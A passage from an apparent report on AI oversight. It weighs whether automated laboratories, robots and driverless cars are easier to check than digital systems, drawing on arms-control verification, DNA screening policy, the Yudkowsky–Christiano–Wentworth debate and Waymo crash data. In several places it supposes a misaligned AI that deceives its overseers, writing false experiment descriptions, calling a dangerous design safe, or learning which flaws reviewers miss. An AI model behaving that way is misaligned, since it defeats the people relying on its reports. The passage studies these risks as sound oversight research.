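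Even so, states agreed to inspections of chemical plants but not biological ones. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this difference to the secrets each industry had to protect. When states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, the chemical industry was mature and already used to government inspectors. The treaty also lets a site lock away data and cover sensitive equipment during an inspection. Biotechnology companies opposed inspections because they had newer discoveries to protect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union violated it in ways that other states found hard to detect. War on the Rocks adds that later talks on creating such a system failed partly for political reasons, including disputes over export controls.

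Vaynman and Volpe wrote about states, but both properties also matter for an automated chemistry laboratory. One clue they consider is how long it takes to convert a civilian facility to military use, since a slow conversion gives observers time to notice. A self-driving laboratory may need only new instructions and different chemicals to switch products, which can leave its overseer almost no time to notice. Another clue is deployment, such as the mobilisation of special military units, but this happens long after the experiment and outside the building, where the laboratory's overseer would not see it.

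Integration affects some overseers more than others. A drug company's laboratory log would show a competitor what the company was working on, so it has good reason to keep the log from regulators and foreign inspectors. Its own safety officer can read the log without that risk. But low distinguishability, the difficulty of telling dangerous experiments from harmless ones, hampers the safety officer as much as the inspector.

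In his 2025 lecture *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, physicist Alex Glaser argues that older nuclear and space technologies were often bulky and had some distinctive features, while newer ones, including autonomous systems, are deeply integrated and often indistinguishable. He suggests designing fusion reactors from the start so that inspectors can check them.

Laboratories could follow the same advice. For example, a machine could set aside a small sample of everything it makes so that a chemist could later confirm what it was. The OPCW notes that standard protocols and digital audit trails may make automated laboratories more transparent, depending on how people design and govern them. A well-designed automated laboratory could be easier to inspect than one where each chemist keeps a paper notebook.

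Harmful and legitimate uses are at least as hard to tell apart in software as in chemistry. A program that searches a network for weaknesses is useful to both the network's defenders and thieves, and Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons in the dead zone too. Software again has the advantage that an overseer can test it in a sandbox, whereas nobody can test an unknown compound on a copy of a person. Tests on cells or animals are the nearest substitute, but they take longer and may wrongly predict the compound's effects on people.

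### One true alarm in 106

Screening experiments automatically would save the overseer from judging every one, but harmful experiments, like the tampered records discussed earlier, are probably so rare that most alarms would be false. Suppose laboratories run 100,000 experiments, of which 10 are harmful. A screen catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average:

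- harmful experiments flagged: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- harmless experiments flagged: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

About one alarm in 106 is true. If a chemist needs half an hour to look into each alarm, checking them all takes about 505 hours, or nearly 13 working weeks.

Catching more of the harmful experiments would hardly change this ratio. A screen that caught all 10 would still give only one true alarm in 101. Cutting the false flags from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, bringing the ratio to about one in 12. The ratio also depends on how common harmful experiments are, which nobody knows. If one experiment in 100,000 were harmful instead of 10, only about one alarm in 1,050 would be true.

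A second check can reduce false alarms if it uses different evidence. Suppose the first screen predicts toxicity and the second is based on who requested the experiment and why. If the second is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, both checks will flag about nine harmful experiments and ten harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct. However, requiring both checks to flag an experiment misses one harmful experiment on average, where the first alone missed half of one. Two toxicity models trained on the same data would help much less, since they would probably flag many of the same harmless molecules.

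Whether one in 106 is good enough depends on the stakes. Finding one harmful experiment takes a chemist about 53 hours, which is little time to spend preventing a mass poisoning but a lot to spend preventing a ruined batch. A government and a small company could reasonably make different choices about the same screen.

The arithmetic is the same for a screen for code or email, but a false alarm can do more damage in a laboratory, because a half-finished reaction or a living culture may spoil during an hour's delay that would leave an email unchanged. Screening the plan before the robot starts avoids most of this loss, but the decision must then be based on what the experiment is expected to produce, which may differ from what it does produce.

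### Lists of chemicals and the rule about purpose

Lists are only part of how governments have tried to solve the problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Vaynman and Volpe describe them as running from substances with few peaceful uses to substances that industry makes in large quantities. Companies use the schedules to determine what to declare and inspectors use them to decide where to look, but the schedules do not define what the treaty bans.

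The Convention treats any toxic chemical, listed or not, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule, called the "general purpose criterion", covers even toxic chemicals invented after the treaty was signed in 1993. *Looking ahead* (2024), an article on how the treaty's verification should adapt, credits it with keeping present and future threats within the ban.

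This solves the legal problem posed by the 8 million products. In practice, an overseer still has to find out an experiment's purpose, and how hard that is depends on the source of the danger. A malicious user can lie about the purpose. If the AI is pursuing a goal its operators did not want, it may write the description of the experiment, so the overseer needs a statement of purpose from a person who actually requested the work.

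An experiment can be dangerous because of an error even when its stated purpose is honest. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, a position paper on AI agents in science, that dangerous steps or by-products can arise while an agent works on a harmless task. Asking about the purpose would not reveal these dangers, but a hazard check might. They also warn that a user can divide a harmful goal into parts that each look innocuous, so somebody has to review the project as a whole, just as a laboratory has to review its purchases together.

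The 2026 report from the OPCW likewise focuses more on context than on molecules. It recommends that the organisation work with its member states to develop a list of warning signs, such as acquiring or making a toxic chemical without a legitimate reason, or unusual patterns of queries to software that plans chemical syntheses. These signs would help an overseer decide which experiments to examine, although a student's odd questions may at first look like a criminal's. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it would depend on states and companies to act on the list.

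### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biology has no equivalent of the chemical inspectors, but companies that produce DNA to order can see what a customer wants to make. Each order contains the DNA sequence, whereas an order for a common solvent reveals almost nothing about what the buyer will do with it. A screener therefore knows what the DNA will be before it is made, but still has to judge what it does and why the customer wants it.

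*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening to reactive steps by government and private companies over several decades. The rules have recently become stricter. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027.

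The policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and screen with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, has verified. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's laboratory. These machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, though limited offline use is allowed under verified conditions. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

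Under the benchtop rule, a physical machine enforces a digital check. The rule resembles the limits on robots and heaters discussed earlier, except that the machine enforces a judgement about what a sequence means instead of a limit on force or temperature, so the restriction is only as reliable as that judgement.

Because the policy works through federal funding, Congress is considering bills that could apply screening to the whole American market. One bill describes screening orders and customers as a stopgap needed immediately to reduce risk in the short term. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter supporting mandatory screening, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The Scientist's opinion article *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity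 to the Honor System* argues that a legal duty to screen is not enough and that the screening technology must also improve.

The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel screening initiatives, which Hopkins (2026) examines in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. She expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening so they can sell to American customers, even without a treaty.

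Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes an American policy that treats some categories of research as too risky to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting on other high-risk work. This involves the people who know what an experiment is for in judging its risk. They may also want the experiment to go ahead, which is a reason for someone outside the project to review it.

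### Quantity, equipment, purchases and containment

People who think physical actions are easier to oversee can reply that an overseer can recognise a dangerous project without recognising a dangerous molecule. According to the OPCW, the need for materials, equipment and practical skill has historically constrained illicit chemistry. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the same obstacles to a biological attack. AI planning tools can, the OPCW adds, make it technically easier to work out a synthesis route, but they do not supply a reactor or load it with chemicals.

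Quantity is the simplest of these clues. A laboratory testing new medicines may need 50 milligrams of a compound. A safety officer can question a request for 20 kilograms, which is 400,000 times as much, without knowing any toxicology. The Convention's rule about quantities works the same way, and an inspector can check a quantity with a scale.

Clues like this also reduce false alarms. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 100,000 experiments use unusually large amounts, and that 8 of the 10 harmful ones are among them. Applied to those 2,000, the same screen raises about 28 alarms, of which between seven and eight are true, or more than one in four. The other two harmful experiments would need some other safeguard, because they would not be screened.

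The reply is strongest for harm that requires large amounts of material, as with the greenhouse gases in the extinction study, because a research laboratory normally has no reason to need industrial vessels or large deliveries of ingredients. It is weaker for a chemical factory, which routinely handles tonnes of material and where a diverted batch might pass for a normal one.

In biology, quantity is a poor guide to danger because a small sample can grow into a large one in ordinary equipment, as the contaminated cell culture described earlier did overnight. Purchases of growth medium or large fermenters may still reveal an attempt to produce an organism in bulk, but someone who needs only a little would not have to buy either.

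An overseer can tell from containment, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, that people expect to handle something hazardous, but not why, since hospitals and vaccine developers work with dangerous organisms and makers of some cancer medicines protect their staff from the product. Checking containment is more useful for catching errors. If an agent plans to make a substance that its laboratory is not equipped to contain, an overseer should stop the experiment even if everyone's intentions are good.

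Cloud laboratories carry out experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet, so the customer need not buy equipment or handle chemicals. OPCW cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running them. It concludes that when customers combine these services with AI planning tools, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture. OPCW sees a growing role for controlling who can use a platform and what jobs they can submit, and for logging both.

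Running an experiment through a cloud laboratory moves much of the evidence about it into digital records, which can help the overseer. A company that sells one ingredient knows only about that sale, while the cloud laboratory has the customer's name, the full instructions, the amounts and the finished product. It can ask what the work is for before starting, and analyse the product before releasing it. But if it checks only whether each instruction is safe for its own machines, it may fail to recognise a dangerous project even though it has all the information it needs.

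## Foreseeing and tracing consequences through long causal chains

When a long causal chain, or sequence of events, links an action to harm, an overseer may be unable to foresee the harm or to trace it back to the action afterward. For example, a chemist can know exactly what an experiment will make without knowing what the product will do once it leaves the building.

### Yudkowsky's argument about uncheckable plans

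Yudkowsky's camera-feed argument concerned evidence of what an AI has already done. Points 28 to 30 of the same list, published by MIRI, concern plans that nobody has carried out yet. They amount to three premises:

- An AI that is more capable than people in some field considers options they would not, so they cannot check them all or foresee everything that might follow.
- Whatever the AI produces passes through the real world, which people understand only partly, before it has its effects.
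- A plan that achieves something people cannot yet do must rely on something the AI knows and they do not.

He concludes that people cannot tell by inspecting such a plan whether it will turn out well. Elsewhere in the list he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. Even if the drawing were accurate and complete, they would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics they have never met.

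Yudkowsky is mainly writing about a plan powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Most laboratory work is far less ambitious. He also writes about understanding all of a plan's effects, but an overseer often only needs to rule out a few of them. Physical limits can rule out some burns and collisions, but an overseer can learn little from them about what a new compound would do in a human body.

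*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the personal views of eight researchers. They largely accepted that a powerful AI would search through options people could not foresee, but they were split on whether a plan could be both powerful and checkable. One strongly agreed that people cannot judge consequences from outputs alone, and added that in many important fields the consequences are also hard to observe or attribute. Another thought overseers might examine the AI's reasoning instead.

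Consequences are hard to foresee and trace through long causal chains whether the action is physical or digital. The effects of a new pesticide depend on soil, rivers and animals, and those of an email depend on what its readers do next.

### Checking and inventing

Paul Christiano, who helped devise the example of the guarded vault, thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking and clearly overconfident. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he cites experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A buyer can test a computer chip without being able to make one, and a mathematician can follow a proof she could not have found.

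Even if checking a plan is easier than inventing it, an overseer may not have enough time to check it. Suppose a plan would take people 10,000 hours to invent and 100 hours to check. If an AI produces one such plan every day, checking them all would require 13 people working eight hours a day.

Recent experience with AI research is consistent with this. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes agents that design algorithms and review each other's work. The reviews caught many bugs, but verification remained the main bottleneck. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that AI systems produce research-like work more reliably than they verify it. It cites evidence that AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent merit than human ideas do when people try them. Christiano could accept all this, since checking can become the bottleneck simply because AI has made inventing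 so easy.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objects more directly that people find only the defects they know to look for. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he points out that someone who knows little about software cannot easily tell a good engineer from a bad one. Hiring an expert to judge does not solve the problem, because the same person has to choose the expert.

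His most vivid example is a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. The lord sees someone run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone, which looks no more dangerous than a ritual. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them. He could test the first claim, but only by mixing explosives at home on the advice of an AI that may be hostile.

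Experts can also miss a flaw in work they can inspect in full. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when each side is right. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can reliably agree whether an answer is correct, from "fuzzy" tasks, where reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as spotting a bus in a photograph. On others, people make systematic errors of judgement. Scientists have often corrected such errors through repeated testing, as when physicists gave up the aether, a substance once thought to carry light. They correct errors more slowly where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology.

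Bowkis and colleagues write about AI that does safety research, but the same division applies to laboratory work. A chemist can measure how much of a compound a reaction produced, but must rely on judgement about whether the compound is safe to release into a river until somebody has studied it there, perhaps for years.

They also warn that training an AI on human approval concentrates its errors among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs have a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 90. They approve 910 designs, of which about 1% are flawed. If the AI learns which flaws get through, and reviewers then catch only 30 of the 100, more than 7% of the approved designs are flawed. The reviewers would see fewer problems and might conclude that the AI had improved.

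### The fusion generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth imagines asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator he can build in his garage. It works as promised, so he posts the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have said yes, but it had no reason to bring this up, and soon anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

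Testing the generator for longer would not have shown what someone could make by rebuilding it, even if it had supplied clean power for a year.

He could have asked a broader question, such as whether sharing the plans was a good idea. In Wentworth's story, this would probably have worked, because the AI answers honestly. An overseer could add a question like "What is the worst thing anyone could do with this?" to every request with almost no extra effort. One commenter goes further, suggesting that the AI should refuse to help until it is confident that the user understands the implications.

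Broad questions help when an overseer forgets to ask about a specific danger. They are less useful if the answer lists 200 possible dangers and the overseer can investigate only five. They may be no use at all if the AI is misaligned, because it could falsely reply that the design is safe. Wentworth accepts that an AI can tell people what to look for if they already have good reason to trust it. Without that trust, the person asking is in the position of the medieval lord.

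Another commenter doubts that a design is all people lack to build a bomb, since they would also need materials and a way to hide the work. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar point about enriched uranium. Wentworth assumes that such obstacles are gone, so his scenario is a poor forecast, though it is still a good test of foresight.

Posting the plans is as irreversible as publishing a model's weights. Wentworth concludes that confining an AI to reversible actions is not a practical safeguard, because an AI that could share no information could do very little. He would rather have designers build in protection once, as with a table saw that stops when it touches skin, than rely on every user to ask the right question.

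### Two hoses and a cardboard box

In 2022 Wentworth and Christiano argued over whether buyers notice serious defects, using a home air conditioner as their example. Wentworth had complained about a top-rated portable model in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*. Its single hose blew heated room air out of a window, so warm air from outside seeped in to replace it. A second hose would let the machine use outside air to carry the heat away. Wentworth argued that buyers feel the cold air in front of them and never think to blame the machine for warm air that enters elsewhere.

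Christiano estimated the loss with a short formula:

L = (O − I) / (E − I)

O, I and E are the temperatures of the outside air, the inside air and the exhaust. Each kilogram of exhaust removes heat in proportion to E − I, and the kilogram of outside air that replaces it brings some back in proportion to O − I. With outside air at 30 °C, inside air at 20 °C and exhaust at 54 °C, the machine loses 10/34 of its cooling, or about 29%. If the exhaust is at 37 °C, it loses 10/17, or about 59%.

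Existing tests did not settle the matter. According to *Preregistration*, which sets out Wentworth's plan and both men's predictions, a product-review site found little difference between one hose and two, but it measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine. The official American efficiency rating gave 80% of its weight to conditions in which the outside air was just 1.6 °C warmer than the room. Very little cooling is lost then, because the air that seeps in is hardly warmer than the air it replaces.

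Wentworth taped together a second hose from cardboard and hung thermometers around a bedroom. He was about 90% confident that the second hose would increase the temperature difference between outside and inside by at least half, and thought the difference would most likely double. Christiano expected an increase of 33% to 43%.

Both were wrong. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that with the fan on low, the room was 11.4 °C cooler than outside with one hose and 12.6 °C cooler with two, an increase of about 10%. On high, the figures were 10.4 and 12.3 °C, an increase of 19%. But the room was 7.3 °C cooler than outside even with the air conditioner off, perhaps because of cool air in neighbouring rooms, so the air conditioner caused less than half of each difference.

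Wentworth then compared the room's temperature with its temperature when the machine was off. By that measure, two hoses cooled it by 2.8 °C and one by 1.4 °C, the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this method because he chose it after seeing the results. He had also taken the machine-off measurement in the evening, when it was cooler outside. Subtracting 7.3 °C from each of the original differences gives two hoses an advantage of about 29% on low and 61% on high. The same afternoon's data can therefore support an advantage anywhere from 10% to 100%.

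Christiano found that he had made two mistakes that happened to cancel out. He had greatly overestimated the exhaust temperature and overlooked how the extra airflow interacts with a house's existing draughts. After also allowing for humidity, he put the loss at 35% to 40%. He guessed that his reasoning about AI contained many similar errors.

Even if everyone had agreed on a figure, it would not have shown that buyers were making a mistake. Wentworth thought a second hose, at about $20, was obviously worth adding to a machine that costs $300 to $500. Commenters replied that one hose had cooled the room comfortably, and that people who need the machine for only a few days a year may sensibly prefer a cheaper, simpler one.

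Wentworth admitted picking the example because it suited him, so it would have been weak evidence for his worldview even if he had been right. The episode still supports each man on one point. Two careful people with a formula and a dozen thermometers could not agree on how badly an ordinary appliance performed, and the published tests had not measured what they were arguing about. But once somebody had asked the question, they could start to answer it with a cardboard hose, which is far easier than inventing an air conditioner. They could also see the result within hours and try again, so their job was easier than that of an overseer who has to wait three months for evidence.

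### Two hundred samples a day

Suppose an automated laboratory develops a new skin cream and sends out 200 samples a day, each to a different person. The cream causes a rash in some people, but only after 90 days. By the time the first rash appears and anyone has a reason to respond, the laboratory has sent out 200 × 90 = 18,000 samples.

AI can make this problem worse by speeding up the work, even if no single sample becomes more dangerous. A laboratory that worked ten times as fast would send out 180,000 samples before the first skin reaction appeared, because the reaction would take just as long to develop.

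The first rash probably won't look like a warning, either. Suppose 1% of users develop it, and these people already get 20 similar rashes a day from other causes. From day 90 the average rises to 22 a day. Over n days the cream adds 2n cases, while the ordinary total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(20n). The extra cases reach three standard deviations after 45 days. By then the laboratory has sent out another 9,000 samples, making 27,000 in all.

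Stopping on that day would not prevent the rashes still to come. The 27,000 samples will cause about 270 rashes, and only 90 have appeared. The other 180 will follow over the next three months unless the cream can be neutralised or the laboratory reaches people in time.

The laboratory could instead begin with a small trial and wait. If it gave the cream to 200 people, there would still be a 13% chance that none of them developed the rash. With 460 people, the chance falls to about 1%. Such a trial would have prevented most of the harm, but only if the people running it examined skin, and it would delay every new product by three months. If the cream damaged the kidneys instead, they might miss the damage in all 460 people.

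### Leaded petrol

Harm is hardest to attribute when each person suffers only a little of it, several causes can produce it, and almost everyone is exposed. Suppose a pollutant lowers each exposed person's score by three points on a test where scores typically vary by 15. No individual score would look unusual. Researchers could detect the difference by comparing about 450 exposed people with 450 unexposed ones, but if everyone were equally exposed, testing more people would not reveal it.

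Companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in 1922 to make engines run more smoothly. Wentworth uses leaded petrol as an example of harm that no laboratory test could have shown, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale.

That is only partly true, because the danger to workers was clear almost at once. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, describes a group of poisonings at a New Jersey refinery in the 1920s, in which 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Production resumed after a brief pause. At a hearing in 1925, many experts warned of the wider risk to health, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

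One of them, the physiologist Yandell Henderson, also foresaw that the harm would be hard to trace to its cause. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* quotes his estimate that 999 ordinary doctors in 1,000 would fail to recognise lead poisoning in someone who had inhaled the metal, because the symptoms differ from those of swallowing it. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018), he also expected leaded petrol to be in nearly universal use before people noticed the harm.

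Researchers could not easily measure small amounts of lead in blood until the late 1960s and early 1970s. By then, hardly anyone with little exposure to lead was left for comparison. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that a survey between 1976 and 1980 found more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 99.8% of young American children. The World Health Organization now advises intervening at that level.

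The best evidence came from removing lead from petrol. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes the first successful American attempt to regulate it, about 50 years after experts first raised the alarm. The share of young children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and the turn of the century. Reductions in lead in food and paint contributed, but they would not explain why blood lead fell in step with petrol lead in country after country.

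The lead also left a physical record in people's hair. *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* (Cerling, Fernandez and Smith, 2026) measured lead in hair that people in Utah had kept from childhood, some of it more than a century old. Average concentrations fell from about 60 parts per million in the 1960s to 0.5 in the 2020s. However, the measurements cannot show how much of the lead came from petrol, because the area also had two large smelters, one of which ran until 1972.

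Leaded petrol therefore supports the premise that matter leaves traces, but the traces were of little use to an overseer at the time. It is weaker evidence that people cannot foresee distant harm, because some experts did foresee the harm from lead. The government let sales continue anyway, so better prediction by an AI would not have helped unless somebody had been willing to act on it.

### Slow harm from software

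Digital actions can have equally long delays. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Customers began receiving the updates in March, and the code lay dormant for up to two weeks. The security company FireEye found it in December while investigating a break-in to its own systems. SolarWinds told regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

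Tracing the cause was much easier than it was for lead because investigators didn't have to invent a new instrument or find an unexposed group. Every customer with the same update had exactly the same file, so investigators could publish its fingerprint and anyone could check for a match in minutes. Working out what the attackers had done inside each network took much longer, and the attackers still had any data they had copied after the file was removed.

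Slow harm in software is harder to trace when no single file causes it. Wentworth describes an executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the programs fail silently. The dashboard improves while customer service keeps getting worse, and no particular change explains the decline.

A recommendation feed may also influence people gradually. Wentworth quotes Christiano's example of persuading a voter, Bob, to support a candidate, Alice. A system can learn by trial and error which messages work because it soon receives feedback on how Bob responds. It cannot learn this way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. If Bob's views change over five years, his friends, his job and the news may all have contributed, much as smelters, paint and petrol contributed to the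 lead in people's blood.

Unlike anyone who studied lead, the company that runs the feed can show recommendations to 100,000 randomly chosen users and withhold them from another 100,000. If about half of each group would otherwise support Alice, chance alone would typically separate the groups by about 0.2 percentage points, so a shift of one point would stand out. But the company has to set up the comparison before most users have been exposed, keep it going until the effect has had time to appear, and ask about the right opinion. Users who see the recommendations may also influence friends who don't, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

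Outsiders usually can't run that experiment, and they also depend on the company for records. The people in Utah had kept their childhood hair for other reasons, but it still preserved evidence of lead. If a company deletes its logs of what each user saw, researchers decades later may have nothing comparable to examine.

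## What robots and driverless cars show

Outsiders can check a driverless taxi more easily than a recommendation feed, because the taxi drives on public roads and American law requires its operator to report crashes. No other AI-controlled machine has as full a public record, so driverless cars are the best available test of both views. General-purpose robots have a much smaller record, mostly from demonstrations and experiments.

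### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, issued its crash-reporting rule in 2021 and amended it for the third time in April 2025, effective that June. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company must report a crash if its automated system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an air bag, among other triggers. Without the 30-second window, a company could avoid reporting a crash if its software disengaged just before impact.

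The number of crash reports is a poor measure of safety by itself, because many reported crashes are scrapes. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 Waymo crashes in six months of federal records. In 41% of the reported crashes that Waymo has analysed, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. For its study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed reports that several companies filed from 2021 to 2024. It judged that a person would probably have told the police about only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes.

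Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot work out how often the competitors' cars crash. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* also reports that Tesla redacts descriptions of what happened from its crash reports, and that China's government releases no public crash data, although Baidu had announced more than 118 million driverless miles for its service by February 2026. An overseer may therefore learn about one crash but not about another that caused the same damage.

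### Waymo's injury figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its published differences and percentages imply roughly these totals:

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
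|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Air bag set off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The human figures come from police records, which Waymo weights towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the last row, Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human figure to match. This adjustment favors Waymo, but even without it, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would be 74% fewer than the approximately 696 that human drivers would have had.

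The IIHS study is a useful check because Waymo did not run it. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the sample there was small.

Infobae reports that some critics object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than newer human-driven cars, from the model years 2018 to 2021. Philip Koopman complains that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams.

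One crash shows what the totals can leave out. On a rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway it was not qualified to use. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. Over the next two minutes, four vehicles steered around it safely. A fifth collided with a pickup truck while trying to do the same, and the truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain.

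Waymo reported this crash to the government but left it out of its comparison with human drivers, which covers only crashes on surface streets in which something touched the Waymo. Requiring contact is fair in one sense, because police records also omit human drivers whose cars weren't hit. But if driverless cars block traffic more often than people do, the comparison will understate the harm they cause.

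Understanding AI reviewed this crash and 77 other serious ones that Waymo reported over seven months. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. When the Waymo may have been at fault, it had nearly always stopped in the wrong place or for too long. This supports the argument that stopping is not always safe, even for a four-wheeled vehicle.

### 275 million miles without a death

Deaths are too rare for the same comparison. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

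(1 − r)ⁿ

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. A driverless fleet that does so has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. Dividing 3 by the death rate gives nearly the same number of miles.

The benchmark has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives the latest figure as 1.10.

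Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of the 275 million needed with no deaths. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would have covered the rest in roughly a week. But in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, was thrown into the path of another car, and died. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and more deaths would raise it further. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test fatalities separately.

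Stronger claims about safety take much more driving to support. Kalra and Paddock found that if a driverless fleet had about the same death rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing reliably that a fleet's death rate was 20% lower than human drivers' would take 11 billion miles, or about 55 years at Waymo's recent pace.

More common harms take fewer miles to measure. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so the shortcut calls for only 14 million miles without such a crash. Waymo can therefore already offer convincing evidence about serious injuries as a group.

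The calculation also holds only if the fleet's risk stays the same, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. At its recent pace, the company would have to leave a single version unchanged for more than 16 months to collect 275 million miles on it. A sensible overseer would not want this because it would leave known faults in place. So although people can notice a fatal crash within minutes, it can take them years to learn whether the current software makes fatal crashes less likely.

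### Correcting the whole fleet

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road that it could not safely cross, and the company found that its software might let other cars do the same. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that all of the nearly 3,800 affected cars had an interim update by the same date. Waymo could update them this quickly because it owns every car and did not have to contact customers. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in May, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026).

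An update that reaches every car may still fail to solve the problem. In the autumn of 2025 NHTSA investigated Waymo's cars for driving past stopped school buses, which Texas officials said had happened at least 19 times. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that all 3,067 recalled cars had new software by 17 November. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told the regulator of five more cases that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem.

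Closed freeway lanes have been even harder. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* describes a June 2026 recall of 3,871 cars because they could enter construction zones. The cars were kept off highways until Waymo had a fix. The November recall described earlier was again for closed freeway lanes.

These recalls count in favour of driverless cars, since nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers in a day. But that speed comes from software, and Railway also changed its deletion rule for every customer within days. The physical setting helped by letting people see the mistake. The crash-reporting rule does not cover a car that passes a school bus without touching anything, so an overseer who relied on crash reports would have missed the problem until a car hit a child. The school district had its own reasons to watch, and it did not need to protect Waymo.

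### The Cruise crash of October 2023

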